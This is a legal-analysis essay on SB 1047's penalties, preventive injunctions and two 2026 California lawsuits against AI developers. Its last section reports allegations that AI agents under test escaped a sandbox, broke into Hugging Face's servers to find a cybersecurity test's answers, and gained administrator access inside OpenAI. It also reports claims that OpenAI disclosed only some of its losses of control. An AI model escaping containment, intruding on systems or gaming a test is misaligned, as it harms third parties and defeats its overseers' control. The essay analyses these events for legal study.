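Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), written to correct false claims by the bill's opponents, said that after the August amendments the attorney general could sue only "once critical harm is imminent or has already occurred". This was wrong because the attorney general could sue for an injunction over any violation without waiting for danger, and the harm that triggered the penalties didn't have to be critical.

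The sponsors' reading of the clause is probably more accurate. Their *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that most fines required harm or an imminent risk, but adds that courts "can also order injunctions", with no such condition. Anthropic's second letter took the same view, which supports the sponsors' reading because Anthropic was a wary developer with every reason to read the clause narrowly.

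The blogger thezvi read the bill closely but misstated when fines apply. In one passage of *Guide to SB 1047*, he tied them to violations that caused or materially enabled critical harm, although a list of amendments further down gives the broader condition. He correctly noted that injunctions were available in all other cases, and wrote that the attorney general could perhaps go to court to get an unreasonable safety plan fixed.

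The amended SB 1047 still let the state ask a court to correct a developer's negligence before a catastrophe was close, though a reader of the Brookings summary would conclude otherwise. Brookings was right that the amendment weakened the bill, since the state lost its power to fine a developer for negligence alone. The state would have had the information it needed to go to court, because the bill required developers to give the attorney general unredacted safety plans and audit reports on request and protected employees who reported violations.

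### How large the penalties were

The maximum penalty depended on the market price of the computing power used in training:

| Value of the computing power | First violation (10%) | Each later violation (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million |

The first row is about the lowest ceiling for a model trained from scratch, because the bill covered such models only above $100 million.

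These fines are large by the standards of workplace safety, but small compared with what a developer could save by breaking the rules. In the earlier example, a developer saves $1 billion a year by skipping a precaution, and a regulator has a 50% chance of catching it. If the model used $1 billion of computing power, the expected fine for a first violation would be $50 million, or 5% of the saving. At the 30% rate, it would be only $150 million. The expected fine for a first violation would exceed the saving only if the computing power had cost more than $20 billion.

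The fine would be better at getting developers to take cheap precautions than expensive ones. If a test costs $5 million, an expected penalty of $50 million is more than enough to deter a developer from skipping it. Getting developers to take an expensive precaution would require the threat of an injunction, because the cost of an injunction has no fixed limit. One that kept a new model off the market for six months could cost its developer far more than $300 million.

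### What "imminent" could mean

The bill defined many terms, including "computing cluster" and "model weight", but not "imminent". A court could have read the word in at least three ways, which the café hatch example helps to distinguish. The owner leaves the hatch open at six in the evening, and the street is empty until a woman comes round the corner at nine.

On the narrowest reading, a risk is imminent only when the accident is about to happen, so the open hatch becomes an imminent risk at nine, when the woman is a few steps away. People normally use "imminent" this way, and the reading fits Calvin's stated purpose for the amendment, which was to rule out premature penalties.

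The rest of the bill also gives some support for a strict reading of "imminent". It banned the release of models with an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm and required reports of incidents that "demonstrably" increased that risk. The legislature used weaker phrases in those provisions than in the one on penalties, so a developer could argue that "imminent" must mean more than a serious danger.

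The clause would still be useful under this reading. A penalty punishes a past violation, so the state could sue after the danger had passed. If the police stopped an attacker an hour before he released a pathogen that a model had helped him make, the developer's violation could have posed an imminent risk even though the attack failed. The state could then seek a fine for the near miss, which negligence law does not allow.

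On a broader reading, a risk is imminent once the danger exists. The hatch is then an imminent risk from six o'clock, because the owner has gone home and nothing more has to go wrong before someone falls in. The bill's wording supports this reading. It applied "imminent" to "risk or threat" and did not require the harm itself to be imminent, and a present risk can lead to an injury much later.

The developer would object that this makes "imminent" redundant, since every release with an unreasonable risk would already involve a present danger. That is mostly true of releases, but clause (1) applied to every duty in the bill, including those to write and publish a plan and to keep the ability to shut a model down. A developer could breach those duties without yet putting anyone in danger, so "imminent" would still exclude many violations. The California Legislature also told courts to construe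 the act "liberally" to achieve its purposes, the main one being to prevent catastrophes.

A court could also weigh the probability of the harm against its severity, and require less urgency when the harm would be worse. A 50% chance that somebody loses $1 million tomorrow is an expected loss of $500,000, while a 0.2% chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe this year is an expected loss of $10 billion. Only the first risk is imminent in the everyday sense. But if the bill was about catastrophes, it would be strange if only the smaller risk counted as imminent.

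This is sensible policy, but it stretches the meaning of "imminent." The word refers to time, and a risk spread evenly over a year is no closer in time when the potential harm is more severe. The weighing fits more naturally into deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, which was a separate question under the bill. This interpretation would also make a fine of up to $300 million depend on an estimate like the 0.2%, which nobody can check.

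Workplace safety law is a useful comparison because it mostly doesn't require a risk to be imminent. A British prohibition notice doesn't require imminence. The American statute requires it for emergency action but not for an ordinary citation. SB 1047 did the opposite, requiring imminence for the ordinary penalty but not for the order to stop.

A court would also have looked at similar wording elsewhere, such as "imminent and substantial endangerment" in federal waste law. On the bill's own text, the second reading seems the best of the three, though not by much, because it fits the grammar and the purpose and doesn't make "imminent" redundant. But a developer facing a nine-figure fine would certainly have argued for the first.

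### Stolen model weights

The choice of reading matters most when a developer has been careless but nobody has been harmed yet. Suppose a developer fails to protect its model properly and a thief copies the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, but nobody has yet used the stolen copy to hurt anyone.

The state might not have to prove imminence if a developer's poor security lets someone steal its model weights. Clause (1) covers a violation that causes "theft or misappropriation of property" and doesn't specify whose property. The weights belong to the developer, so the violation has arguably caused a theft from the developer itself. A court might decide that the clause protects only other people's property, since it would be a little strange to fine a company for being the victim of a theft. But the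 literal reading is not absurd, because the bill required reasonable security precisely to protect the public from the dangers of stolen weights.

If the court rejected that argument, the outcome would depend on what "imminent" means. If it means that harm must be about to happen, the state would need to know who took the weights and what they were planning. A thief who meant to sell them to a rival company would probably not pose an imminent risk, whereas a group preparing a cyberattack would. If a present danger is enough, the state would only need to show that the model could do grave damage in the wrong hands and that the developer could no longer control the copy.

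An injunction would come too late for the stolen model, because the bill's shutdown requirement applied only to copies that the developer controlled, and a court order to a developer can't retrieve a file from a thief. The attorney general could still ask a court to make the developer secure its other models. An injunction would be far more useful before the theft, once an audit or a whistleblower had revealed the weak security. The attorney general could then sue under clause (4), regardless of what "imminent" means.

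### A released model that helps with weapons

Suppose a developer releases a model that gives usable instructions for making a biological weapon. Outside testers discover this, and there is no sign that anyone has tried to use the instructions.

The developer would start with the definition of critical harm, which excludes harm caused by information from the model that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Calvin's example of something that would count was a model combining obscure virology papers that otherwise only an expert could have put together. If the testers' results were similar, the developer had probably broken the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk.

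The readings differ most clearly on whether the state could fine the developer. If an attack must be about to happen, the state could not impose a fine until somebody starts building a weapon. If a present danger is enough, it could impose one from the day of release, because anyone can ask the model for help and only luck prevents an attack. Weighting the risk by severity would also allow a fine from release, since the possible harm is mass death.

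Even if the developer withdraws the model after six months and nobody has misused it, a court could still impose a fine if it required a present danger, because the violation posed an imminent risk while the model was available. It could not impose the fine if it required an approaching attack.

An injunction would work well here if the developer runs the model on its own computers, because a court could order it to add safeguards or to withdraw the model until it had done so. If the developer had published the weights for anyone to download, an injunction would help little more than it does after weights are stolen.

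### A developer that skipped its tests

Finally, suppose a developer's safety plan promises tests for dangerous capabilities, and the developer releases the model without running them. Nobody knows whether the model is dangerous, because the tests might have shown it. Florida alleges something similar about GPT-4o, but SB 1047 would have made the promise part of a legal duty.

The developer has broken at least two duties: to implement its plan as written and to assess the model before release. Under the April version, that would have been enough for a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost. Anthropic's proposal would also have allowed some form of early action, because the developer had failed to implement its plan. But the final bill probably allowed no large penalty under any of the three readings, because clause (1) required that the violation itself pose the imminent risk,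 and skipping a test doesn't make a model more dangerous.

The attorney general could argue that releasing an untested model is dangerous in itself, just as driving with your eyes shut is. That argument would be persuasive if similar models had already failed the same tests. But if the model were quite unlike earlier ones, the state would be seeking a fine because nobody could rule out a catastrophe, which can hardly count as an "imminent" risk.

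The remaining remedy is an injunction. Under clause (4), the attorney general could ask a court to order the developer to run the tests, and perhaps to suspend the release until it had the results. Testing would burden the developer much less than withdrawing the model for good, and it would provide evidence of the danger instead of a guess. But the bill left injunctions to ordinary California law, so the attorney general would still have to persuade a judge that an untested model threatened irreparable injury, without the test results that could best prove it.

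## Injunctions against harm that has not yet happened

Courts have long ordered people to stop before they do any damage. In *Graigola Merthyr Co Ltd v Swansea Corporation*, a 1928 dispute over a reservoir that threatened to flood a mine, an English judge called this "protective justice" and "a very old principle". Lawyers call such an order a preventive injunction, or in England a *quia timet* injunction, Latin for "because he fears". The person asking for one has to show that the harm is likely, imminent and serious enough, and courts differ on how much of each they require.

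Suppose a developer announces that it will release a new model next month without running the tests for dangerous capabilities that it promised in its safety plan. Credible experts think, based on tests of similar models, that there is a 1% chance that someone will use it within two years in an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, but there is a 99% chance that no such attack happens. The state asks a court to block the release.

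### The English test

In 1885 a paper manufacturer asked an English court to stop an alkali works from dumping waste upstream, because it might leak into the river water he used. Judge Pearson ruled in *Fletcher v Bealey* that a claimant who has not yet suffered damage must prove "imminent danger" and that the expected damage would be very substantial. He was inclined to add that it must be irreparable.

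The manufacturer lost but could sue again if the danger became imminent. According to a later judgment reproduced in DLA Piper's *Authorities Bundle* (2022), Pearson thought that care at the works could prevent a leak, and that somebody might discover how to make the waste harmless before it began to flow.

An AI developer would make both of these arguments, saying that its safeguards might stop an attacker and that researchers might invent better ones within two years. The state could easily prove that the harm would be grave and irreparable, but not that it was imminent. Permission to sue again would also help the state much less than it helped the manufacturer, who would probably have seen the waste coming. A pathogen attack seems more like an example a lawyer gave in the later case, of a factory chimney that might collapse onto the house next door and give the people inside no time to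 protect themselves.

English judges have since relaxed the rule about timing. In *Hooper v Rogers*, a 1974 Court of Appeal case, a man had cut a track into the hillside below his neighbor's farmhouse. A surveyor expected the slope to erode until the house lost its support, but couldn't say when. The man argued that the damage was neither certain nor imminent. Lord Justice Russell replied that "imminent" only means the claimant must not come to court too early. Nobody had suggested any way to save the house except restoring the slope, so there was no reason to wait.

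Russell added that the probability of injury is "not an absolute standard", and that the court should aim for justice in all the circumstances. The neighbor received £750 instead of an order to restore the slope. He could not have won ordinary damages for the threat to his house, because the house was still undamaged, but the court could award money in place of an injunction it had the power to grant.

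Under *Hooper v Rogers*, the two-year wait would no longer defeat the state's claim, but the 1% chance of harm still might. The trial judge in that case had found "a real probability, not just a possibility" of damage to the farmhouse, and nobody knows whether Russell would have accepted a 1% chance of something far worse.

The most systematic version of the test comes from *Vastint Leeds Bv v Persons Unknown*, a 2018 case in which a landowner wanted to keep caravans, fly-tippers and illegal raves off its site. Mr Justice Marcus Smith asked two questions:

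1. Is there a strong probability that the defendant will violate the claimant's rights unless the court stops it?
2. If it did, would the harm be so grave and irreparable that an immediate injunction at that point, with damages later, would be inadequate?

The answer to the first question depends on what counts as the violation. If the violation is killing people, the probability is 1% and the claim fails. But suppose a statute makes it unlawful to release an untested model and lets the state enforce that duty. The developer has already announced the release, and Marcus Smith treated a defendant's own statements as important evidence of what it will do. A violation is then almost certain, and the court moves on to the second question. The state has a strong case on that question because no later order could undo any deaths. Marcus Smith held that a court must bear in mind very serious and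 irreversible consequences even when they are only one of many kinds of harm that might follow.

A duty of this kind, like the one in Britain's 1974 Act, helps a regulator get an injunction as well as a conviction. To grant the injunction, the court has to predict only a breach of the duty, which is much easier than predicting a catastrophe.

A judge of the Federal Court of Australia was more generous still, calling the approach in *Fletcher v Bealey* "unduly restrictive" and suggesting that a real risk of more than trivial injury might be enough. *Don't even think about it…* (Dobson, 2025) summarizes the current English test as what is fair and just in all the circumstances. The state's claim could succeed under that test, but no developer or regulator could use it to predict the result.

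### The federal tests in the United States

American federal courts are stricter, at least in the test they state. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because the sonar could injure whales and other marine mammals. They asked for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the court decides the whole case.

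To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff must show that it will probably win at trial, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the injunction is in the public interest. The lower courts had required plaintiffs with a strong case to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court held that this was too lenient and that the harm must be likely.

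An attack with a 1% chance of happening over two years is not likely in any ordinary sense, and the harm has to be likely before the trial ends. If the trial is six months away and the risk is spread evenly over the two years, the chance of an attack by then is 0.25%. The number of deaths doesn't help with this part of the test, because severity affects only the balance of hardships and the public interest. A plaintiff could therefore pass this part by showing a 60% chance of losing one rare tree, but not by showing a 1% chance of losing 100,000 people.

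If a statute required the tests, the state could make one good reply, which is that their absence is itself a harm, and a certain one. The environmental statute in *Winter* required agencies to study the effects of major projects in advance, and the justices acknowledged that part of the harm it guards against is acting without that information. They found it relevant that the Navy had trained in those waters for 40 years, and that this was not "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects". The release of an untested model looks much more like such an activity. The Court did not decide whether an argument like the state's would work.

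A court may refuse an injunction even when harm is likely. In Winter v. NRDC (2008), the Navy won because the Supreme Court found that its need for realistic training outweighed any injury to whales, and the Court deferred to senior officers on the training's importance. If the federal government wanted a new AI model for military use, officials could tell a judge that delay would endanger the country, and the judge might well defer to them.

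In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2021) said that people exposed to a risk of harm can seek an injunction if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial", but that the risk alone does not entitle them to damages. A credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists, but for 6,332 of them there was no proof that it had sent the flag to anyone. Those 6,332 claimed damages for the risk that it might have done so, and lost. The Court gave the example of a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver and, because she arrives safely, cannot sue for damages.

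This resembles the rule for the woman who steps around the open hatch, but the justices were interpreting the Constitution, which limits who can sue in federal court. They added that Congress can't avoid that limit by giving every citizen a right to sue over any breach of a pollution law. A private right not to be exposed to dangerous models would therefore be open to constitutional challenge in federal court if it let unharmed people claim damages.

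A private plaintiff might not get an injunction either. In a country of 340 million people, a 1% chance of 100,000 deaths gives the average resident about a 1 in 340,000 chance of being killed. The justices gave no figure for a "substantial" risk, but they held that the danger of TransUnion sending out the flags was too speculative. The state is a more natural plaintiff because it can cite the danger to the whole population.

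### California's rule for public bodies

California makes it easier for public bodies to get an injunction. IT Corporation ran a hazardous-waste site in Imperial County under a permit that, as the trial judge read it, covered little more than geothermal waste and pesticide containers. The county's planning director found that about 66% of the waste arriving over two months came from other industries. The county asked for a preliminary injunction, and the judge granted it. IT objected that the judge had not weighed the hardship to each side.

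In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, Bird (1983) upheld the injunction for a unanimous California Supreme Court. She reasoned that when a legislature bans an activity and specifically authorizes injunctions against it, it has already decided that the activity causes significant public harm. A public body enforcing such a law therefore has to show only that it will probably win at trial, so the county did not have to prove that the waste would poison anyone. Once the public body shows this, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.

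The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the injunction would do it grave or irreparable harm. The court then weighs the actual harm to each side and the strength of the legal case. IT would have lost a good deal of revenue, but Bird held that this was not enough, partly because the company could still accept the waste its permit allowed. In a 2020 case against Uber, judges went further and held that a company suffers no grave or irreparable harm merely because a court forbids it to break the law. The California Court of Appeal later quoted that decision.

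If a California statute required the tests and authorized injunctions, as SB 1047 would have done, the state would start by proving that the developer had skipped them. That proof would depend on the developer's records, and the 1% would be irrelevant. The court would presume harm to the public, which would also make it easier for the state to deal with a danger that only the missing tests could reveal. The developer would have to show that waiting for the tests would do it grave harm. A trillion-dollar company would struggle to show this for a delay of a few weeks, but a start-up running out of money might succeed.

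Without such a statute, the state would have to use California's general test, which weighs the state's chance of winning and the harm to each side while they wait for trial. A stronger legal case makes up for less severe harm, and vice versa, according to *Tentative Ruling Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, a California trial judge's ruling.

### Weighing a small chance against a huge loss

Justice Ginsburg, dissenting in *Winter*, defended a sliding scale, under which courts had sometimes accepted a lower likelihood of harm when the plaintiff was very likely to win. She did not think the majority had ended this practice. The sliding scale would help a state that can easily prove a violation but can't show that a disaster is likely.

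Blocking the release because of the 1% also requires a standard under which the severity of a harm can make up for its low probability. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took this view in a data-security case against LabMD, a medical laboratory. According to Paul Hastings' *11th Circuit to FTC*, the FTC held that a practice can be unfair if the potential injury is large, even if it is unlikely.

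The argument for such a scale starts from the purpose of a preliminary injunction. A judge who rules before trial might be wrong, and Bird wrote that the test should minimize the harm that a wrong interim decision may cause. Let p be the chance that the state wins at trial, H the expected harm to the public if the judge refuses the injunction, and D the developer's loss if the judge grants it. The judge should grant it when

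p · H > (1 − p) · D

Suppose the state has a 60% chance of winning, the trial is six months away, and the delay would cost the developer $2 billion. The chance of an attack before trial is 0.25%, so the expected loss is 250 lives. If the court values each life at $10 million, H is $2.5 billion. The left side is 60% of $2.5 billion, or $1.5 billion, and the right side is 40% of $2 billion, or $0.8 billion. The left side is larger, so the judge should block the release even though an attack before trial is unlikely.

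This seems right to me as arithmetic, but it depends heavily on the 1%.

If the experts had said 0.5%, the left side would fall to $0.75 billion and the judge should allow the release. Two honest experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of two for a model that nobody has tested.

*The Black Hole Case* (2009) examines a lawsuit to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, over fears that it would create a black hole and destroy the planet. The article argues that the usual analysis "begins to unravel" when the alleged harm is the end of the world. If each life is valued at $10 million, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so even a one-in-a-million chance is an expected loss of $80 billion. If courts applied the formula alone, a plaintiff could stop almost any activity by showing a tiny chance that it would cause extinction.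 A federal court dismissed the collider case for lack of jurisdiction, without weighing the expected loss.

The majority in *Winter* avoided this problem by requiring that harm be likely, and described an injunction as an "extraordinary remedy" that requires a clear showing. But its rule excludes low-probability risks backed by good evidence along with fanciful ones. A better rule would require solid evidence of the danger before a court considers its severity. Results from tests of similar models could meet that requirement, though an untestable theory usually could not. Judges would still have to decide what counts as solid evidence, as they already do in most cases involving experts.

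California's presumption avoids most of this difficulty because the legislature decides in advance which conduct is too dangerous. The judge has to estimate the danger only if the developer proves that the injunction would cause it grave harm.

### Why the order has to be specific

A state that passes one of these tests still has to tell the court what to order. The FTC's case against LabMD, which tested samples for cancer, shows how this can go wrong. Somebody, probably LabMD's billing manager, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the manager's work computer, against company policy. This exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people, and a data-security firm downloaded it. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

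In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Tjoflat (2018), writing for a federal appeals court, threw out the Commission's order against LabMD because it did not tell the company what to do. He assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had been negligent and had broken the law. He explained the problem with the order by imagining an attempt to enforce it.

Suppose the FTC tells a judge that LabMD has disobeyed the order because its program lacks some measure, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program doesn't need x, and the FTC's expert disagrees. The order doesn't mention x, so the judge can't tell which expert is right, and the FTC can't prove a violation by the clear and convincing evidence that contempt requires. If the judge orders x anyway, the FTC can return to ask for y and then z. Tjoflat wrote that the FTC would in effect become LabMD's chief executive, with the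 court as its operating officer.

He also thought it could be unconstitutional to punish a company for failing to follow an FTC order it could not understand. The penalty could be up to $41,484 for each violation, or for each day of a continuing one. Similarly, in the English case *Morris v Redland Bricks Ltd*, Lord Upjohn held in 1969 that a defendant must know "exactly in fact what he has to do", so that he can instruct his contractors.

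An order to "take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties" would probably fail for the same reason. A court can use that standard to decide whether a developer was careless, but can't repeat it as an order. Someone has to turn the duty into specific instructions, so Anthropic's objection that officials may be wrong about which precautions work applies here too. *LabMD* binds only federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but federal rules require every federal injunction to describe what it forbids or requires "in reasonable detail".

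### Orders that a developer could follow

Tjoflat suggested that a narrower order might have survived, one telling LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorized programs. Orders to a frontier developer could be just as concrete:

| Aim | Probably too vague | Probably specific enough |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run | Train models responsibly | Do not resume training Model A before March 1 |
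| Isolate tests | Keep cyberattack tests reasonably secure | Do not run cyberattack tests on any computer that can reach the internet |
| Admit an auditor | Allow adequate oversight | By Monday, give the named auditor access to Model A and its test records for 90 days |
| Test before release | Test models adequately | Do not release Model A until the named laboratory has run the listed tests and filed the results |

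An order to stop a training run is simple to understand, and compliance is fairly easy to check because a large run uses a great deal of computing power. But it is also the hardest kind of order to justify, because the state would have to explain why training the model is dangerous when nobody outside the company can use it yet, and a long pause could cost the developer billions of dollars. The order would also have to define the model carefully, or the developer could start a nearly identical run under another name.

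The isolation order is closest to the one Tjoflat had in mind. It deals with a known danger, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The plaintiffs in two pending California lawsuits are asking judges to act against dangers of this general kind. The order would not prevent a released model from helping someone make a weapon.

An order to admit an auditor burdens a developer much less than an order to stop work, which helps the state when a court balances the hardships. But it is a mandatory injunction, meaning one that requires the defendant to do something, and *Vastint Leeds Bv v Persons Unknown* confirms that these are harder to get than orders to refrain. In California the presumption for public bodies covers both kinds of injunction, though judges look more closely at mandatory ones, according to a case summary by the law firm Severson. An order to follow the auditor's "reasonable recommendations"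 would bring back the dispute over x, y and z. If the auditor found a serious flaw, the state would have to ask the court to change the injunction, and the developer would be entitled to notice and a hearing first.

For the untested model, the most useful order is probably the one that forbids release until the model is tested. It is a prohibition rather than a requirement to act, the developer can end it by running the tests, and the results would be better evidence than the experts' 1% estimate. If the model failed, the state could return to court with a stronger case for a longer ban.

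Returning to court takes time, though. The FTC filed its complaint against LabMD in August 2013, issued its order in July 2016 and lost in court in June 2018, by which time the laboratory had closed. Preliminary injunctions are much faster, but an order that names one model does not cover the next. A developer that releases several models a year could therefore obey every order and still have a model on the market that no order covers.

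## Two California lawsuits that ask a court to act before a catastrophe

In November 2026, plaintiffs in two lawsuits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to restrain AI developers before a catastrophe. On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, and asked the court to stop all of them from building more capable models. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI alone and asked the court to order it to change its practices. Both suits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which long predates modern AI. As of mid-November, no judge had ruled on either suit.

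### The attack on Hugging Face

Both complaints begin with the same incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks in a sandbox, a testing environment that should have had no internet access. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the models' agents got out, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face's servers. California alleges that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and that roughly 700 later joined the attack. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that Hugging Face logged about 17,600 actions by the attackers between July 9 and 13. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

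Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The damage was small for such a large operation. The agents got into five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models or data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

California Attorney General Bonta also alleges that in May and June OpenAI's agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, where programmers share code, and made about 17,000 edits to a site called DseWiki. He alleges that other agents got administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. None of these incidents appears to have physically injured anyone.

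### The nonprofits' request for a freeze

The four nonprofits are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey. They call five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems
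- developing artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack into other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The hacking and escapes have already happened on a small scale, though the companies might argue that internal tests don't count as deployment. The nonprofits' case against the other three practices depends mostly on predictions.

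The plaintiffs want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to bar AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). This order would be much broader than a ban on releasing one model until its developer has tested it, and harder to write. A new model might be better than its predecessor at programming and worse at translation, so the judge would have to specify which abilities count and how to measure them. Otherwise the order would be too vague to enforce, as the FTC's order against LabMD was.

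The companies have said little about the suit. Meta declined to comment, and the others did not immediately respond to reporters.

### Executives' warnings as evidence

The nonprofits quote the people who run the companies because nobody can testify about the effects of a catastrophe that has not happened. Irreplaceable Education Fund cites Sam Altman's 2015 remark that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world." It also cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". Another source it cites is a Google DeepMind paper warning that artificial general intelligence could plausibly arrive by 2030 and cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity".

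These quotations have some legal advantages as evidence. Courts usually exclude hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert, but they make an exception for an opponent's own statements. A company would also find it awkward to tell a judge that a danger is fanciful after its chief executive has described it in public. The quotations are good evidence that the developers knew people might be at risk.

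They are much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, or how soon it might come. Altman made his remark years before he became OpenAI's chief executive. Amodei's 25% forecast is about AI in general, has no deadline, and covers more outcomes than extinction. A judge deciding whether to block Anthropic's next model would need to know how much that model adds to the danger, and the 25% doesn't help much with that. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, considered the evidence that AI systems had got around safety controls credible but the claims about existential threats speculative. A judge may well divide the evidence in the same way, even though many experts take the larger danger seriously.

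Using warnings this way could also discourage them. If a candid estimate of the danger helps a plaintiff shut down a company, the company's lawyers will tell executives to stop giving estimates. Some warnings would continue, because a company selling shares has to tell investors about serious risks, as Anthropic did. But those disclosures cover risks to the company, which include only some of the risks to everybody else.

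### Stopping a company that "proposes" to break the law

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, even when the parties aren't competitors. A practice is "unlawful" if it violates almost any other law, so plaintiffs can use this statute to enforce duties that other laws create. Section 17203 lets a court issue an injunction against anyone who engages, has engaged or "proposes to engage" in such a practice.

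That wording helps with enforcement before harm. Suppose a city requires a barrier around every open hatch, and the café owner announces that he will leave his open tonight without one. He is proposing to do something unlawful, so a court can order him not to, even though the hatch is still shut. AI developers also announce many of their plans, including plans for more capable models.

But the plan has to be unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and California has no statute that forbids training a more capable model. So the nonprofits argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems. These phrases closely follow the definition of a nuisance in California's Civil Code.

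The nonprofits could not easily sue for public nuisance directly, because California lets a private plaintiff do so only if the nuisance has caused it a special injury beyond what everyone else suffers. By treating the nuisance as an unlawful business practice, they can sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which has a different standing requirement.

### The need to have lost money or property

Until 2004, anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. Some lawyers abused this by threatening small businesses over trivial violations when they had no client the business had harmed. California's voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires private plaintiffs to have suffered an actual injury and "lost money or property" because of the practice they are suing over.

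The California Supreme Court read this requirement fairly generously in *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011). Shoppers had bought locks labeled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts. The locks worked, but the court held that shoppers who would not have bought them without the label had lost money. The loss can be small, but it has to be economic, so fear of a catastrophe is not enough.

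A more useful precedent for the nonprofits is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of acting against doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association, which represents doctors, spent about 200 staff hours investigating the policy and advising its members. The California Supreme Court held that an organization loses money or property when it diverts resources to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission. The mission has to be genuine, and the organization can't count money it spends on the lawsuit.

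The nonprofits claim this kind of loss. According to Swenson, they say they diverted resources from other planned work to address the harms the companies' models could cause. An established consumer group that moved staff from product recalls to AI agents would have a fairly good claim. The Alliance for Secure AI might find it harder to show a diversion, since it presumably planned to work on dangerous AI anyway.

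The nonprofits would also have to connect their spending to an unfair practice by each company they want to stop. Work they did in response to the Hugging Face attack might support a claim against OpenAI, but it would be harder to connect that work to anything Google or Meta did.

The statute therefore lets a court stop an unlawful practice before it begins, but a private plaintiff must already have lost something because of the company's conduct. Under *Aetna*, that loss can be the cost of responding to a threat, much as the cost of medical checkups was a present loss for the neighbors in *Potter*. The plaintiffs here want an injunction, not damages, so courts have less reason to fear a flood of damages claims. The federal constitutional limits in *TransUnion* don't apply in state court.

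A public official can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without having lost anything, so the attorney general is a much more natural plaintiff in a case about future harm.

### What California alleges against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI took models it knew were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it misled the public about its precautions. His office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

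The deception claim does not depend on an attack. If OpenAI told the public that it tested models in secure sandboxes with constant monitoring, and it didn't, the statement was misleading as soon as OpenAI made it. California could in principle have sued in June, before the agents reached Hugging Face. But it would have needed to know that the statement was false, which only people inside OpenAI could easily have known. Bonta's office announced its investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30, more than two months after the attack became public.

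The state still complains that it lacks information. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta's office accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", public information and redacted summaries. A lawsuit gives the state another way to get the records it wants, because a judge can order OpenAI to hand them over and penalize it for refusing.

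The figure of 80 warrants caution until then. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) notes that the Guardian reported the figure without explaining what the incidents were. The losses of control might range from an agent opening a web page without permission to an intrusion into a government health database.

On its cover page, the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code provision on public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53, California's 2025 law on AI safety plans, as a separate basis for the suit, though Bonta could still argue that a violation of SB 53 was an unlawful business practice. He accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own policies, which is close to the conduct SB 53 covers. But the two older, broader laws let him challenge the testing itself without first showing that OpenAI departed from a written plan.

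### How much OpenAI might have to pay

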